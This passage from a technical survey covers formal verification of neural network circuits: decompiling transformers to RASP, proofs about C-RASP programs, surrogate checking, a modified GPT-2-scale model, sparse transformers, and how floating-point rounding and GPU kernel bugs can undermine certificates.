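These results depend on a network built for verification. Training removed connections partly to reduce the number of cases to check, and networks that failed the check got more training. An ordinary recurrent network or transformer doesn't have internal states this convenient for verification.

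### Programs decompiled from transformers

RASP is a family of small programming languages whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer, such as selecting earlier positions and averaging what they contain. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translated small transformers, trained in the usual way, into RASP programs.

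An exact translation of a transformer into a program provably exists if every normalization layer can be replaced by a linear formula without changing the outputs. The translation holds only up to the transformer's maximum input length, and the program can be very long. For a transformer that finds the most frequent letter in a string, with four layers of four attention heads each, the program has 16,201,616 lines. A second stage removes parts that have little effect and replaces others with simple standard operations, which reduced this program to three lines.

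Huang and colleagues count a shortened program as successful if it matches the transformer on at least 90 percent of randomly sampled inputs. To match on an input, it must make the same prediction at every position that counted in training. The transformers had trained on inputs shorter than 50 tokens, and the comparison used inputs of up to 150 tokens. The method succeeded for nine of the 14 formal languages on which transformers still worked beyond their training lengths.

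The exactness theorem doesn't cover the shortened programs, so they have only this sampling test behind them.

One of the shortened programs checks brackets nested up to four deep. It calculates the shares of tokens so far that are opening and closing brackets, and allows the string to end when the two shares are equal. A single unclosed bracket makes the shares differ by about 0.7 percentage points after 150 tokens, but by only 0.007 after 15,000. The program's rule stays the same at any length, but a transformer that uses it has to detect smaller differences as the input grows. Agreement between the program and the transformer at 150 tokens is therefore weak evidence that they agree on much longer inputs, even if the transformer can read them.

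### Proofs about C-RASP programs

C-RASP is a version of RASP based on counting. A program for balanced brackets needs four rules, which it evaluates at every position:

```
opens     = number of [ so far
closes    = number of ] so far
violation = closes > opens
accept    = no violation so far, and opens = closes
```

Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, developed the first automatic method for verifying C-RASP programs. They translate two programs into Lustre, a language for embedded control systems, and use the tool Kind2 to check whether they accept the same strings. If the programs differ, Kind2 can return a string that only one of them accepts.

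A proof by induction can cover inputs of every length. Suppose one program counts opening and closing brackets separately, while another stores only the difference. Before the first symbol, the stored difference equals opens minus closes, because all three are 0. Each opening bracket raises both values by 1, and each closing bracket lowers both by 1, so if they are equal at one position, they are equal at the next. Since they start equal, they are equal at every position in every string.

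The counts can grow without limit, and checking C-RASP programs is undecidable in general, so the tool may run out of time. Jiang and colleagues used it to shorten programs. A search finds a smaller program that fits a set of examples, and Kind2 compares it with the original. If Kind2 finds a counterexample, the method adds it to the examples and searches again. This resembles Angluin's algorithm, but the equivalence check is sound, whereas Weiss and colleagues used an approximate one. With a limit of 300 seconds, the method succeeded for 15 of the 18 languages in the main results, and it took 21 rounds for balanced brackets.

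The resulting certificates cover strings of every length, but they apply only to programs. Jiang and colleagues construct their programs from examples or other programs, not from a trained transformer. Other researchers have conjectured that C-RASP captures exactly the languages that transformers can learn well enough to handle inputs longer than those in training. Even if this is true, it doesn't show that a particular transformer computes a particular program.

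To extend the guarantee to a transformer, someone would have to prove that the transformer matches the program on every input it can read. Decompilation could supply the program, since Huang and colleagues prove that part of their language is equivalent to C-RASP if intermediate values are rounded. But their evidence that a shortened program matches the transformer is still the 90 percent sampling test, so a proof about that program would not apply to the transformer.

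## Checking a stand-in or a modified network

When a solver can't handle a transformer, researchers can fit a simpler network to the circuit and check that network instead, or they can change the original until a solver can handle it. Either way, the proof applies to the simpler or modified network, and a conclusion about the original needs further evidence.

### Fitting a surrogate to the circuit

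A *surrogate* is a simpler model that a researcher checks in place of one that is too hard to encode. Somani uses small ReLU networks, because solvers handle them well. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the circuit C on the domain D and record its projected decisions.
2. Train a small ReLU network S to reproduce these decisions, and compare S with C.
3. Search a family of short programs for one, P, that fits the examples.
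4. Have a solver look for an input in D on which P and S choose differently.

If the solver finds none, it has proved a claim about the surrogate. Two links have to hold before the claim reaches the circuit:

> for every x in D, S(x) = C(x)
>
> for every x in D, P(x) = S(x)

Together, the two links give P(x) = C(x) for every x in D. Suppose D has 1,000 inputs and the researcher compared S with C on only 900 of them. The solver can still prove the second link, P(x) = S(x), for all 1,000, but C may differ from S on the other 100. If S is wrong on one of those inputs, the proof guarantees that P is wrong in the same way.

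A counterexample needs a similar check, because an input on which P and S disagree may show only a flaw in the surrogate. The researcher has to run the circuit on that input too.

The first link limits how useful the method is. Anyone who checks it on every input has to run the circuit on all of them, and could compare the program with the circuit directly. The surrogate is then mainly useful for testing many candidate programs. If the domain is too large for a complete run, the first link usually depends on a sample, and so does the conclusion. Proving the first link instead would require encoding the circuit, which the surrogate was meant to avoid.

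Somani tried the method on a circuit for quotation marks and one for counting brackets. Every candidate program read the tokens one at a time, updated a stored state whenever a token met some condition, and computed the answer from the final state.

The quotation program fitted all its examples but failed on [2, 0, 2], the double quotation mark between two exclamation marks described earlier. The surrogate and the circuit both output a single mark there, so the counterexample also holds for the circuit. The program gave the answer a person would give, so it described the task correctly but not the circuit. This mistake is easy to make when the examples include only inputs that the circuit gets right. No other program of this form matched the circuit either, though a program of a different form might.

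For brackets, the program matched both the surrogate and the circuit on every input in the bounded domain, so it describes the circuit on that domain. Extending this result to the full model that the circuit came from would also require showing that the circuit matches that model.

### Changing a model the size of GPT-2

The other approach is to change the network itself. Somani did this with a model about the size of GPT-2, after repeated failures to find a small exact circuit in an unmodified network.

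The first changes, made before training, were to use sparsemax in the attention heads and LeakyReLU in the neurons. LeakyReLU is a version of ReLU that multiplies negative values by a small constant instead of setting them to zero.

Next, Somani removed all 25 normalization layers. Each of these divides a list of activations by their standard deviation, so the divisor depends on the input. Over 5,000 further training steps, Somani gradually replaced these divisors with fixed numbers. Dividing by a fixed number is linear, so each division could then be merged into the weights next to it.

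| Model | Loss on web text | Compared with the ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model of this size | 3.1340 | – |
| With sparsemax and LeakyReLU | 3.1969 | +0.0629 |
| The same, after removing normalization | 3.2056 | +0.0716 |
| Sparsemax, LeakyReLU and a solver-friendly normalization from the start | 3.3300 | +0.1960 |

Removing normalization added only 0.0087 to the loss. In total, the changes up to this point added 0.0716, so the model gives the correct next token about 7 percent less probability on (geometric) average. That is a modest increase in loss for a model that is much easier to verify, and it is much smaller than the increase from training with a special normalization from the start.

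Somani then replaced the attention heads selected for the quotation task with short programs. Each program selects positions by a fixed rule based on which tokens appear where, so it doesn't need products of queries and keys. Learned weights still determine what the head reads from those positions and what it writes to the rest of the model.

### Keeping the model from going around the program

A model with a new program in it usually needs further training, which can make the program irrelevant. Somani saw this in the 8,000-parameter model from the solver experiments. After ordinary training, the model behaved almost exactly as it had originally, but it no longer needed the program because other parts of the network had taken over the task. A second training method penalized the model for doing well when one of the replaced heads was missing. The mechanism then moved to a different head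 later in the network. Somani finally got a circuit that depended on its programs by replacing that head too and by removing the programs during training, both one at a time and together.

For the larger model, Somani used a simpler safeguard and froze every weight outside the program heads. Calibration, the further training that adapts the model to its programs, could change only the weights the program heads use to read and write. Hashes of the frozen weights let anyone confirm that they did not change.

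This guarantees that calibration can't create a new way around the program. If someone sets the program heads' output to zero, the weights that calibration changed have no effect, and all the other weights are the same as before. So for every input x,

> calibrated model without the program heads, on x = uncalibrated model without the program heads, on x.

The equation holds for any amount of calibration and needs no testing, but it doesn't rule out that the model already had a way to bypass the program.

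### What the solver proved

The resulting circuit is a chain with three connections. The token embeddings (the numbers that represent each token) feed the first layer of neurons, which feeds the program head, which feeds the output scores. Somani checked the chain for the same four properties as the small circuits (equivalence, invariance, necessity and robustness), and all four held on the fixed list of 1,280 prompts. Removing any one connection changed the decision on 640 of those prompts.

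All this took 66.61 seconds, almost none of it spent on the solver's comparisons. Fixing the prompt also fixes the positions that the program selects. The checker then uses exact fractions to work out whether each neuron's input is positive or negative. This reduces the whole circuit to two exact scores for the solver to compare, so the equivalence check is a complete run in exact arithmetic.

The necessity result is less impressive than it looks. In a single chain, cutting any connection stops information about the opening mark from reaching the output. The circuit would then presumably give the same answer to every prompt and get half of them wrong.

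### Deriving the robustness radius

With normalization gone, the earlier limit on how far a gap between two scores can shrink also gives the largest safe change to the last activations. Suppose candidate y leads candidate t by a margin m, and their scores give activation i the weights u_y,ᵢ and u_t,ᵢ. The most harmful change moves every activation by the full ε, in whichever direction reduces the margin, and so lowers it by ε times the sum of the absolute differences between the weights. The decision is safe as long as this is less than m, so the radius is

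> ρ = m / (sum over i of |u_y,ᵢ − u_t,ᵢ|).

With several competitors, the radius is the smallest of these values.

For example, suppose there are three activations, with weights (0.5, −1, 2) for a single quotation mark and (1.5, 1, −1) for a double one. The differences are −1, −2 and 3, and their absolute values add up to 6. If the single mark leads by 0.12, the radius is 0.12/6 = 0.02. Raising the first two activations by 0.02 and lowering the third by 0.02 produces a tie. Any larger change of this kind reverses the decision, so the formula gives the exact limit rather than a cautious estimate.

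The smallest radius among the 1,280 prompts was 0.01515, about 50% larger than the 0.01 that Somani required. Because there are only two candidates, the divisor is the same for every prompt, so the least robust prompt is the one with the narrowest margin.

The radius describes the circuit on its own. In the full model, many other components also add to the same activations. During the removal of normalization, Somani measured a standard deviation of about 0.3 near the model's output, about twenty times the smallest radius. The robustness proof therefore can't show that the full model would make the same decision as the circuit.

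### Another route to the same answer

Somani also tested the model with only the selected heads removed. It still chose the right quotation mark on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, or 98 percent. Always giving the same answer would be right on 640.

The calibration guarantee implies that this other route was already in the model before calibration. The circuit can do the task on its own, but the rest of the model can do it almost as well without the selected heads. The XOR network had the same kind of redundancy.

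Removing a connection changes 640 decisions in the isolated circuit, where no other component can compensate, but removing the selected heads from the full model leaves at most 24 wrong answers. This seriously weakens the claim that the verified circuit explains the model. The heads may decide only those 24 prompts, or they may usually determine the answer, with the other route as a backup. An interchange intervention on the full model could distinguish these cases. It would insert the program head's output from a prompt with a double mark into a run on a prompt with a single mark, then check whether the answer follows the head or the rest of the model.

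Somani states that the proof is about a "calibrated artifact, not the unmodified model", and does not claim that the circuit is the smallest possible or that the model has no other mechanism for the task. The result is also limited to the 1,280 prompts that Somani used for every step from choosing the programs to verifying the circuit, and the known counterexample lies outside them.

### Programs in place of heads in ordinary models

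Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, replaced attention heads in language models with Python programs and left the rest of each model unchanged. They gave a language model a summary of where each head looks and had it write programs that reproduce the pattern. Writing programs for all 1,664 heads in four models cost about $150. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16 percent on average. Scores on question-answering tests stayed about the same with up to 30 or 40 percent of the heads replaced.

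In GPT-2, replacing heads with programs gave nearly the same test scores as deleting them, until about half the heads were replaced or deleted. In TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, the same was true up to about a third. Good test scores in these ranges are therefore weak evidence for the programs, since a model that works without a head will also do well with a program in its place. Perplexity, a more sensitive measure, was lower with programs than with deletion at every level tested in GPT-2 and in a Llama model with three billion parameters.

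Another reason for caution is that for 96 percent of GPT-2's heads, the best-fitting program was one the language model had written for a different head. Many heads attend mostly to the first token, so a program that does the same will fit many of them without capturing how they differ. Hayes and colleagues tested their programs on samples of text, so they have no proof for any domain, but they worked with models people actually use.

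### Networks built to become programs

Designing a network to be readable may be easier than modifying one afterward. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) introduces the *Discrete Transformer*, which stores its intermediate results as separate numbers instead of mixing them in long lists. Each attention head learns to copy a number from a single position, and each small group of neurons usually reads only two numbers. During training, the network gradually moves from blending many options to choosing one.

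The researchers then extract a program piece by piece. They test whether each head looks a fixed distance back or picks the largest or smallest recent value, and a search program finds a formula for each group of neurons. For a task that compares the last two bits, x and y, the extracted code simplifies to roughly

> 0.99x + 0.99y − 2.00xy + 0.01.

With the coefficients printed in the code, the results for the four possible inputs are 0.006, 0.995, 0.995 and −0.014. Rounded to whole numbers, they are 0, 1, 1 and 0, which is XOR. These four cases prove that the printed program does the task, but not that the network does, because the head patterns and the neuron formulas both come from samples of the network's behavior.

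Zhang and colleagues also tested the programs by measuring accuracy on a test set. The programs had perfect accuracy on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers. Accuracy was 99 percent on binary addition, 98 percent on balanced parentheses, 67 percent on binary division by three and 2 percent on a simulation of magnetism. A complete check would have taken little compute for several tasks, since the sequences have ten entries and ten bits have only 1,024 combinations.

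These networks can do much less than ordinary transformers, and the researchers acknowledge that the design gives up some expressive power and capacity. They trained each one- or two-layer network on one small task and left out tasks whose rules their formulas couldn't express. The design also partly determines how a network does its task. When the task was to return the larger of the last two numbers, the network normally used arithmetic, but without its neurons it learned to use attention alone. An explanation of such a network is therefore poor evidence about how an ordinary transformer does the same task.

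### Transformers with mostly zero weights

Weight-sparse transformers keep more of the ordinary transformer design. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right closing quotation mark, they searched for the smallest circuit that still did the task well, replacing all activations outside it with their averages.

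The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with the same overall loss. One circuit for closing quotations has nine connections, few enough to draw in full. To check the circuits, the researchers measured how well each one did the task alone and how much worse the model did without it. They didn't compare circuit and model on every input. A circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 percent.

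Gao and colleagues acknowledge that these checks are weaker than causal scrubbing. The circuits performed much worse when the rest of the model was replaced with activations from random inputs instead of averages. The models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. The researchers don't expect such models ever to match the most capable ones.

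*weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a later replication, reports that the search for a small circuit can produce mechanisms that the model doesn't use. In one test, the circuit had to predict "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, which makes no sense as language. The search still found a circuit that was right more than 95 percent of the time, using about 30 components, compared with about ten for the sensible task of predicting "he" or "she".

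Another task was to complete a sentence about two people with "him" or "her", referring to the first person. In the examples used for the search, the two people always had different genders, so a circuit could also succeed by looking at the second name and choosing the opposite pronoun. Many of the circuits did this, and they were wrong almost every time when both people had the same gender. The full model was still right 81 percent of the time in those cases.

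The replication replaced removed components with zeros instead of averages, which gave smaller circuits and may have made the problem worse. Its results are stronger evidence against the search method than against sparse training. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models, which gives some support for sparse training.

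### When the changed network is the one in use

A proof about a modified network may be exactly what someone needs to decide whether to rely on a system. The complete check of the collision-avoidance network was a proof of this kind, because it covered the network with an added rounding step. If the modified network has replaced the original, nobody has to show that the two work the same way.

The proof still has to cover the model that people use. Somani verified a three-connection circuit, but a deployed language model would include all the other components, which also affect the scores. To extend the result to the full modified model, someone would have to run it on the 1,280 prompts and confirm that it makes the same decisions as the circuit. That takes very little time, but the result would still cover only two candidate tokens and a fixed list of prompts.

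A 7 percent loss of probability may be acceptable in exchange for a useful guarantee, but a thousandfold increase in computation is acceptable only for small, specialized models. Somani suggests that program heads might also work in ordinary models with softmax, because the proof doesn't have to encode the frozen parts of the network. If so, some of the earlier changes would be unnecessary.

A modified network can at best suggest what to look for in the original. For example, Gao and colleagues found a circuit for nested lists that averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. They predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full sparse model failed in this way, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

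They also trained sparse models together with *bridges*, small translators between a sparse model's activations and those of an ordinary model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. The effect was weaker for a second task, which depended on how a line of code began.

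Both results suggest that sparse and ordinary models share some mechanisms. But the models can share a weakness for different reasons, and a successful change to one signal doesn't show that the rest of the computation matches. An explanation that starts from a sparse model still has to be checked against the ordinary model on every input in the domain.

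## From the certificate to the program that runs

A solver proves a statement about formulas, but people use a program running on a particular machine. Even if the proof is correct, the program may disagree with the explanation because the computer rounds its numbers, someone exported the wrong formulas, or the GPU code has a bug. A bug in the solver could also make the proof itself wrong. Running the program on every input avoids most of these problems because it tests the program directly.

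### Rounding, and why order matters

Most proofs treat weights and activations as exact real numbers. Computers usually store them in a *floating-point* format, which keeps a fixed number of significant binary digits. The common 32-bit format keeps 24, so it can't store 16,777,217, which is 2²⁴ + 1. Adding the same three numbers in two different orders then gives different results:

> (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0
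>
> (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

In the first order, the computer rounds the sum in brackets back to 16,777,216, so the total comes out as 0 instead of 1. Suppose this total is the score for a single quotation mark, and a double mark scores 0.5. A proof that uses exact arithmetic would correctly conclude that the single mark wins, but a program that adds in the first order would choose the double mark.

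Few networks contain numbers that large, but a claim with no margin for rounding error can fail on ordinary numbers too. The two-input network from the beginning had a certificate that its output stays within 0.1 of the larger input, for inputs from 0 to 10. On (10, 0) the exact output is 10.1, which the 32-bit format can't store. The program returns about 10.1000004, more than 0.1 away from 10, so the certificate is true for the formula but not for the program. A tolerance of 0.1001 would have made it true for both on this input.

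There are standard limits on how large such errors can get. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, uses one that holds for every order of addition. For a sum of n products in 32-bit arithmetic, the error is at most about

> n × 2⁻²⁴ × the sum of the products' absolute values.

With 512 products of size 1 or less, the error bound is 512 × 2⁻²⁴ × 512, or about 0.016. The actual error is usually much smaller because the individual errors partly cancel.

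A bound that covers every order of addition is useful because the user often doesn't know which order the program uses. GPUs split long sums among many threads, and the split can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed together.

### Certificates that failed on real programs

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point error can invalidate real certificates. They used a complete verifier to certify that small changes to an image would not alter a network's answer, then found changes within the certified limits that did alter it when the network ran in PyTorch, a standard software library. They tried five implementations on ordinary processors and GPUs, which rounded differently, so each needed its own search. The failures were near-ties because the search looked for images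 at the edge of what the verifier would certify.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the exact output, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed program might give. They built test networks whose behavior depended on the precision or order of the arithmetic, and none of the verifiers they tested caught all of them. Interval bounds are practically sound if they follow the same fixed order, precision and rounding rules as the program. If the order can vary, bounds calculated for one order may not contain the outputs produced by another.

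Even a verifier that makes no rounding errors can issue false certificates. Murray tested one that computes in exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of correctness. For three normally trained networks, Murray's counterexamples in 32-bit arithmetic changed the image by about two millionths or less. Those in 16-bit arithmetic changed it by up to about 0.009, still well below the usual sizes of 0.14 to 0.3. A search at the usual sizes in 32-bit arithmetic found no counterexamples. After Murray altered the weights to magnify rounding errors, some certificates for ordinary test images were false at the usual sizes too, although the networks' accuracy hardly fell.

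Rounding is therefore probably a minor risk, except near ties, if the user trained the network in the normal way and runs it in 32-bit arithmetic. The risk is much more serious when the weights come from someone with a reason to deceive the verifier.

### What the main proofs assume

Somani's proofs concern a circuit exported as exact fractions. To connect that circuit to the running program, Somani compared its scores with PyTorch's and measured a maximum difference of 1.11 × 10⁻⁸. Somani doesn't prove that the difference can never be larger, or claim that every machine would produce the same bits.

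The robustness proof for the GPT-2-scale circuit helps here, though Somani introduced it for another purpose. It shows that the decision stays the same even if each of the last activations changes by up to 0.01. If someone proved that rounding in the earlier steps changes these activations by less than 0.01, they would only have to bound the rounding in the final scores.

Rounding can also make a correct export look wrong. When Somani merged the fixed normalization steps into the neighboring weights, the new model seemed to differ substantially from the old one. The comparison used BF16, a 16-bit format with only eight significant binary digits, and two algebraically equal calculations rounded differently. Somani then repeated the merge in 64-bit arithmetic and compared the models in 32-bit arithmetic. The largest difference between scores was 0.0000658, and the top token was always the same.

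In *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse*, Hara and Watanabe guard against rounding error in the checker's calculations but not in the network's. The checker rounds its intervals outward after every addition and multiplication. An interval that touches both sides of a decision threshold never counts as a pass, however slight the overlap.

Their circuit for "has a father" shows how much the number format can matter. The barely positive value that decides the answer for a person without a father is the sum of three parts:

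> 1.1168 − 1.8405 + 0.7284 = 0.0047

In 32-bit arithmetic, neighboring numbers of this size are about 0.0000001 apart, so the sign is probably safe. Rounding the three parts to BF16 gives

> 1.1171875 − 1.84375 + 0.7265625 = 0.

The circuit happens to treat zero as positive, so this rounding alone wouldn't change its answer, but the whole margin is gone.

The compact proofs of Gross and colleagues have a gap in two places. Their theorem is about real numbers, but they ran both the procedure that calculates the accuracy bound and the network itself in floating point. If rounding changes the calculated bound b by less than ε, and changes the network's true accuracy by less than ε′, then

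> accuracy of the running network ≥ b − ε − ε′.

With b = 95 percent, ε = 0.1 percentage points and ε′ = 0.2 percentage points, the guarantee falls to 94.7 percent. Gross and colleagues left bounding both errors to future work, expecting that existing verification methods could do it. For ε′, it would be enough to bound the share of inputs whose top two scores are so close that rounding could swap their order.

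### Leaving room for rounding

If one proof shows that the exact network stays within δ of the explanation, and another that the program stays within r of the exact network, then the program stays within δ + r of the explanation. For a claim about decisions, the winning score must lead by more than rounding can reduce that lead.

Murray turns this into a practical check for robustness. The researcher runs the program on one input and measures the winner's lead. A certificate for every input within distance d requires

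> measured lead − L·d − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

Here L is the most the exact lead can change per unit of distance. E₁ limits the rounding error on the measured input, and E₂ limits it on any other input in the region. If the measured lead is 2, L is 3 and d is 0.3, moving within the region can reduce the lead by at most 0.9. If E₁ is 0.1 and E₂ is 0.2, rounding can reduce it by at most another 0.3. A lead of at least 0.8 remains, so the certificate holds for the program as well as for the formula.

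To get the error limits, Murray follows the worst possible rounding error through the network one layer at a time, while checking that no value grows too large for the format to store. Running the same weights in 64-bit arithmetic can tighten the limits, because it shows how far off the 32-bit activations actually are on the measured input. These are the shares of test inputs that received a certificate:

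| Task | Ignoring rounding | With rounding limits | With 64-bit measurements too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Pictures of clothing | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| Particle physics data | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| Small photographs | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The loss is largest for photographs because rounding errors grow with the size of the input, and photographs are very large inputs compared with the changes that the certificate must cover. A network of the same design for handwritten characters lost only 1.16 percentage points. In 16-bit arithmetic, the method could not certify any inputs.

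It takes a few milliseconds per input, but covers only networks that have no attention and use activations, like ReLU, that add no rounding. A transformer would need further limits for the products and exponentials in its attention heads.

Jia and Rinard suggest avoiding the problem by using networks that compute in whole numbers. Adding whole numbers gives the same result in any order, as long as the totals stay within the range the computer can store.

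### Proving the claim about the wrong formulas

Before a solver can start, a program has to translate the network into formulas. If the translation swaps two token numbers, leaves out a constant or transposes a weight matrix, the solver may produce a valid proof about a different network from the one in use, and no check inside the solver will catch the error.

One test is to run the exported formulas and the original network on the same inputs. On a finite domain the test can cover every input, as it did for the 128 inputs to each of Somani's small circuits. On a continuous domain it can cover only a sample, although most translation mistakes would probably affect many inputs and show up quickly.

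Somani also compared two ways of encoding the GPT-2-scale circuit. One keeps every intermediate value as a variable and takes about 494 seconds to build for a single prompt. The other, which Somani used for the final proof, computes the values in advance and is much faster. The two encodings agreed on the eight prompts Somani tried with both. A mistake in one encoding would probably have caused a disagreement, but a mistake in the exported weights would affect both.

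### Errors in the GPU code

Even with correct formulas and weights, a network's output depends on *kernels*, the programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on a GPU. A kernel may use hundreds of threads that share memory. If one thread reads a value that another writes, and nothing enforces the order, the kernel has a *data race*, and its output can depend on timing.

Tests often miss races because the timing that triggers them may be extremely rare. Small numerical mistakes are also hard to spot. A faster kernel usually adds numbers in a different order, so testers accept small differences in the output. The error from a bug, such as a missing step that limits large values, may stay within the accepted range on the test inputs.

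Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, built a tool called Volta that compares a fast kernel with a simple reference version:

1. Volta runs each kernel on symbols instead of numbers, which gives a formula for every output.
2. It records which threads read and write each memory location, and stops if it finds a race or a group of threads waiting for each other forever.
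3. If it finds neither, a theorem guarantees that every possible timing of the threads gives the same formulas.
4. It rewrites the two kernels' formulas in a standard form and checks whether they are equal.

Volta proved that several fast attention kernels match a simple one, in less than three minutes each. The general-purpose solver Z3 returned "unknown" for the three hardest comparisons. Volta also found races in three of the seven kernels from a well-known NVIDIA tutorial. Those three relied on groups of threads staying in step, which newer GPUs don't guarantee. While checking a kernel written by a language model, the researchers found that GPUs could read past the end of a 48-element array without crashing, and that NVIDIA's checking tool could miss it. Volta reports such reads as errors.

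A pass from Volta means the kernels are equal over the real numbers. Volta treats a conversion from 32 to 16 bits as if it changed nothing, so a separate rounding bound is still needed. It also requires fixed sizes, doesn't support square roots, and checks only the first block of threads, assuming the others behave the same way.

### Errors in the verifier

Jia and Rinard note that two well-known verifiers, Reluplex and MIPVerify, have occasionally given wrong results on large problems. One reason is that solvers for neural networks do their own calculations in floating point for speed.

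A good safeguard is a solver that writes out its proof for a separate, much simpler program to check. Take the case that a solver could rule out in the earlier example, because its conditions contradict each other:

> x ≤ 0.5, y ≤ 1, x + y ≥ 1.999

The proof needs only one step, which is to add the first two conditions. The result, x + y ≤ 1.5, contradicts the third. If the solver split the problem into cases, the checker also confirms that the cases cover every possibility and that each ends in a contradiction. The checker doesn't have to search for a proof and can use exact fractions, so a bug in the solver can at worst produce a proof that the checker rejects.

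The proof may be very long, because the number of cases can double with each ReLU. Gross and colleagues accept only proof systems in which checking time grows in proportion to the proof's length, so the time is at least predictable. A proof checker also works only from the exported formulas, so it can't detect errors in their translation.

Many projects have only tested their checkers. Hara and Watanabe, for example, gave theirs two rules that differ only for points with 33 or more links, to check that it didn't stop counting too early. Murray proved the mathematics behind the rounding check in the proof assistant Rocq, but the roughly 2,000 lines of Python that perform the check have no such proof. Murray tested part of this code against the results of an earlier, formally verified program.

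### Tying the certificate to exact files

A later reader also has to know that the certificate belongs to the network they have. A hash of the weights can confirm this, because changing even one weight will almost certainly change the hash. Somani recorded hashes of the model, the prompts and the tokenizer's vocabulary. The vocabulary matters because a different one could turn the same text into different tokens. Hara and Watanabe use hashes to link each circuit to its extracted formula and to the earlier circuits it depends on.

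Matching hashes show that two people have the same files, but not that the proof is right. The same weights can also give different outputs with another library or GPU, which may do the arithmetic differently.

### A checklist for a published certificate

To recheck a certificate, another person needs the information in the left column. The right column gives the corresponding details for Somani's quotation circuit.

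| What to state | Somani's quotation circuit |
|---|---|
| The explanation, the outputs compared, the tolerance and the rule for ties | A short program; the choice between a single and a double quotation mark |
| The domain, as a list or an exact rule | 1,280 listed prompts, half for each mark |
| Which network the proof covers, and any ablation values | A three-connection circuit in a modified model, with zeros for everything outside it |
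| Hashes of the weights, inputs and vocabulary | Recorded |
| The arithmetic used in the proof | Exact fractions |
| The smallest margin, and any proved limit on rounding | The last activations can each change by just under 0.01515; no proved limit on rounding |
| How the export was compared with the running network | Largest measured difference in scores: 1.11 × 10⁻⁸ |
| The number format, software, hardware and batch size of the running program | 32-bit PyTorch, with no proof about other setups |
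| The verifier, its version and settings, and a proof file or other means of rechecking | Public code and a record for every prompt |
| Every inconclusive result and known counterexample | No inconclusive results; one counterexample outside the domain |
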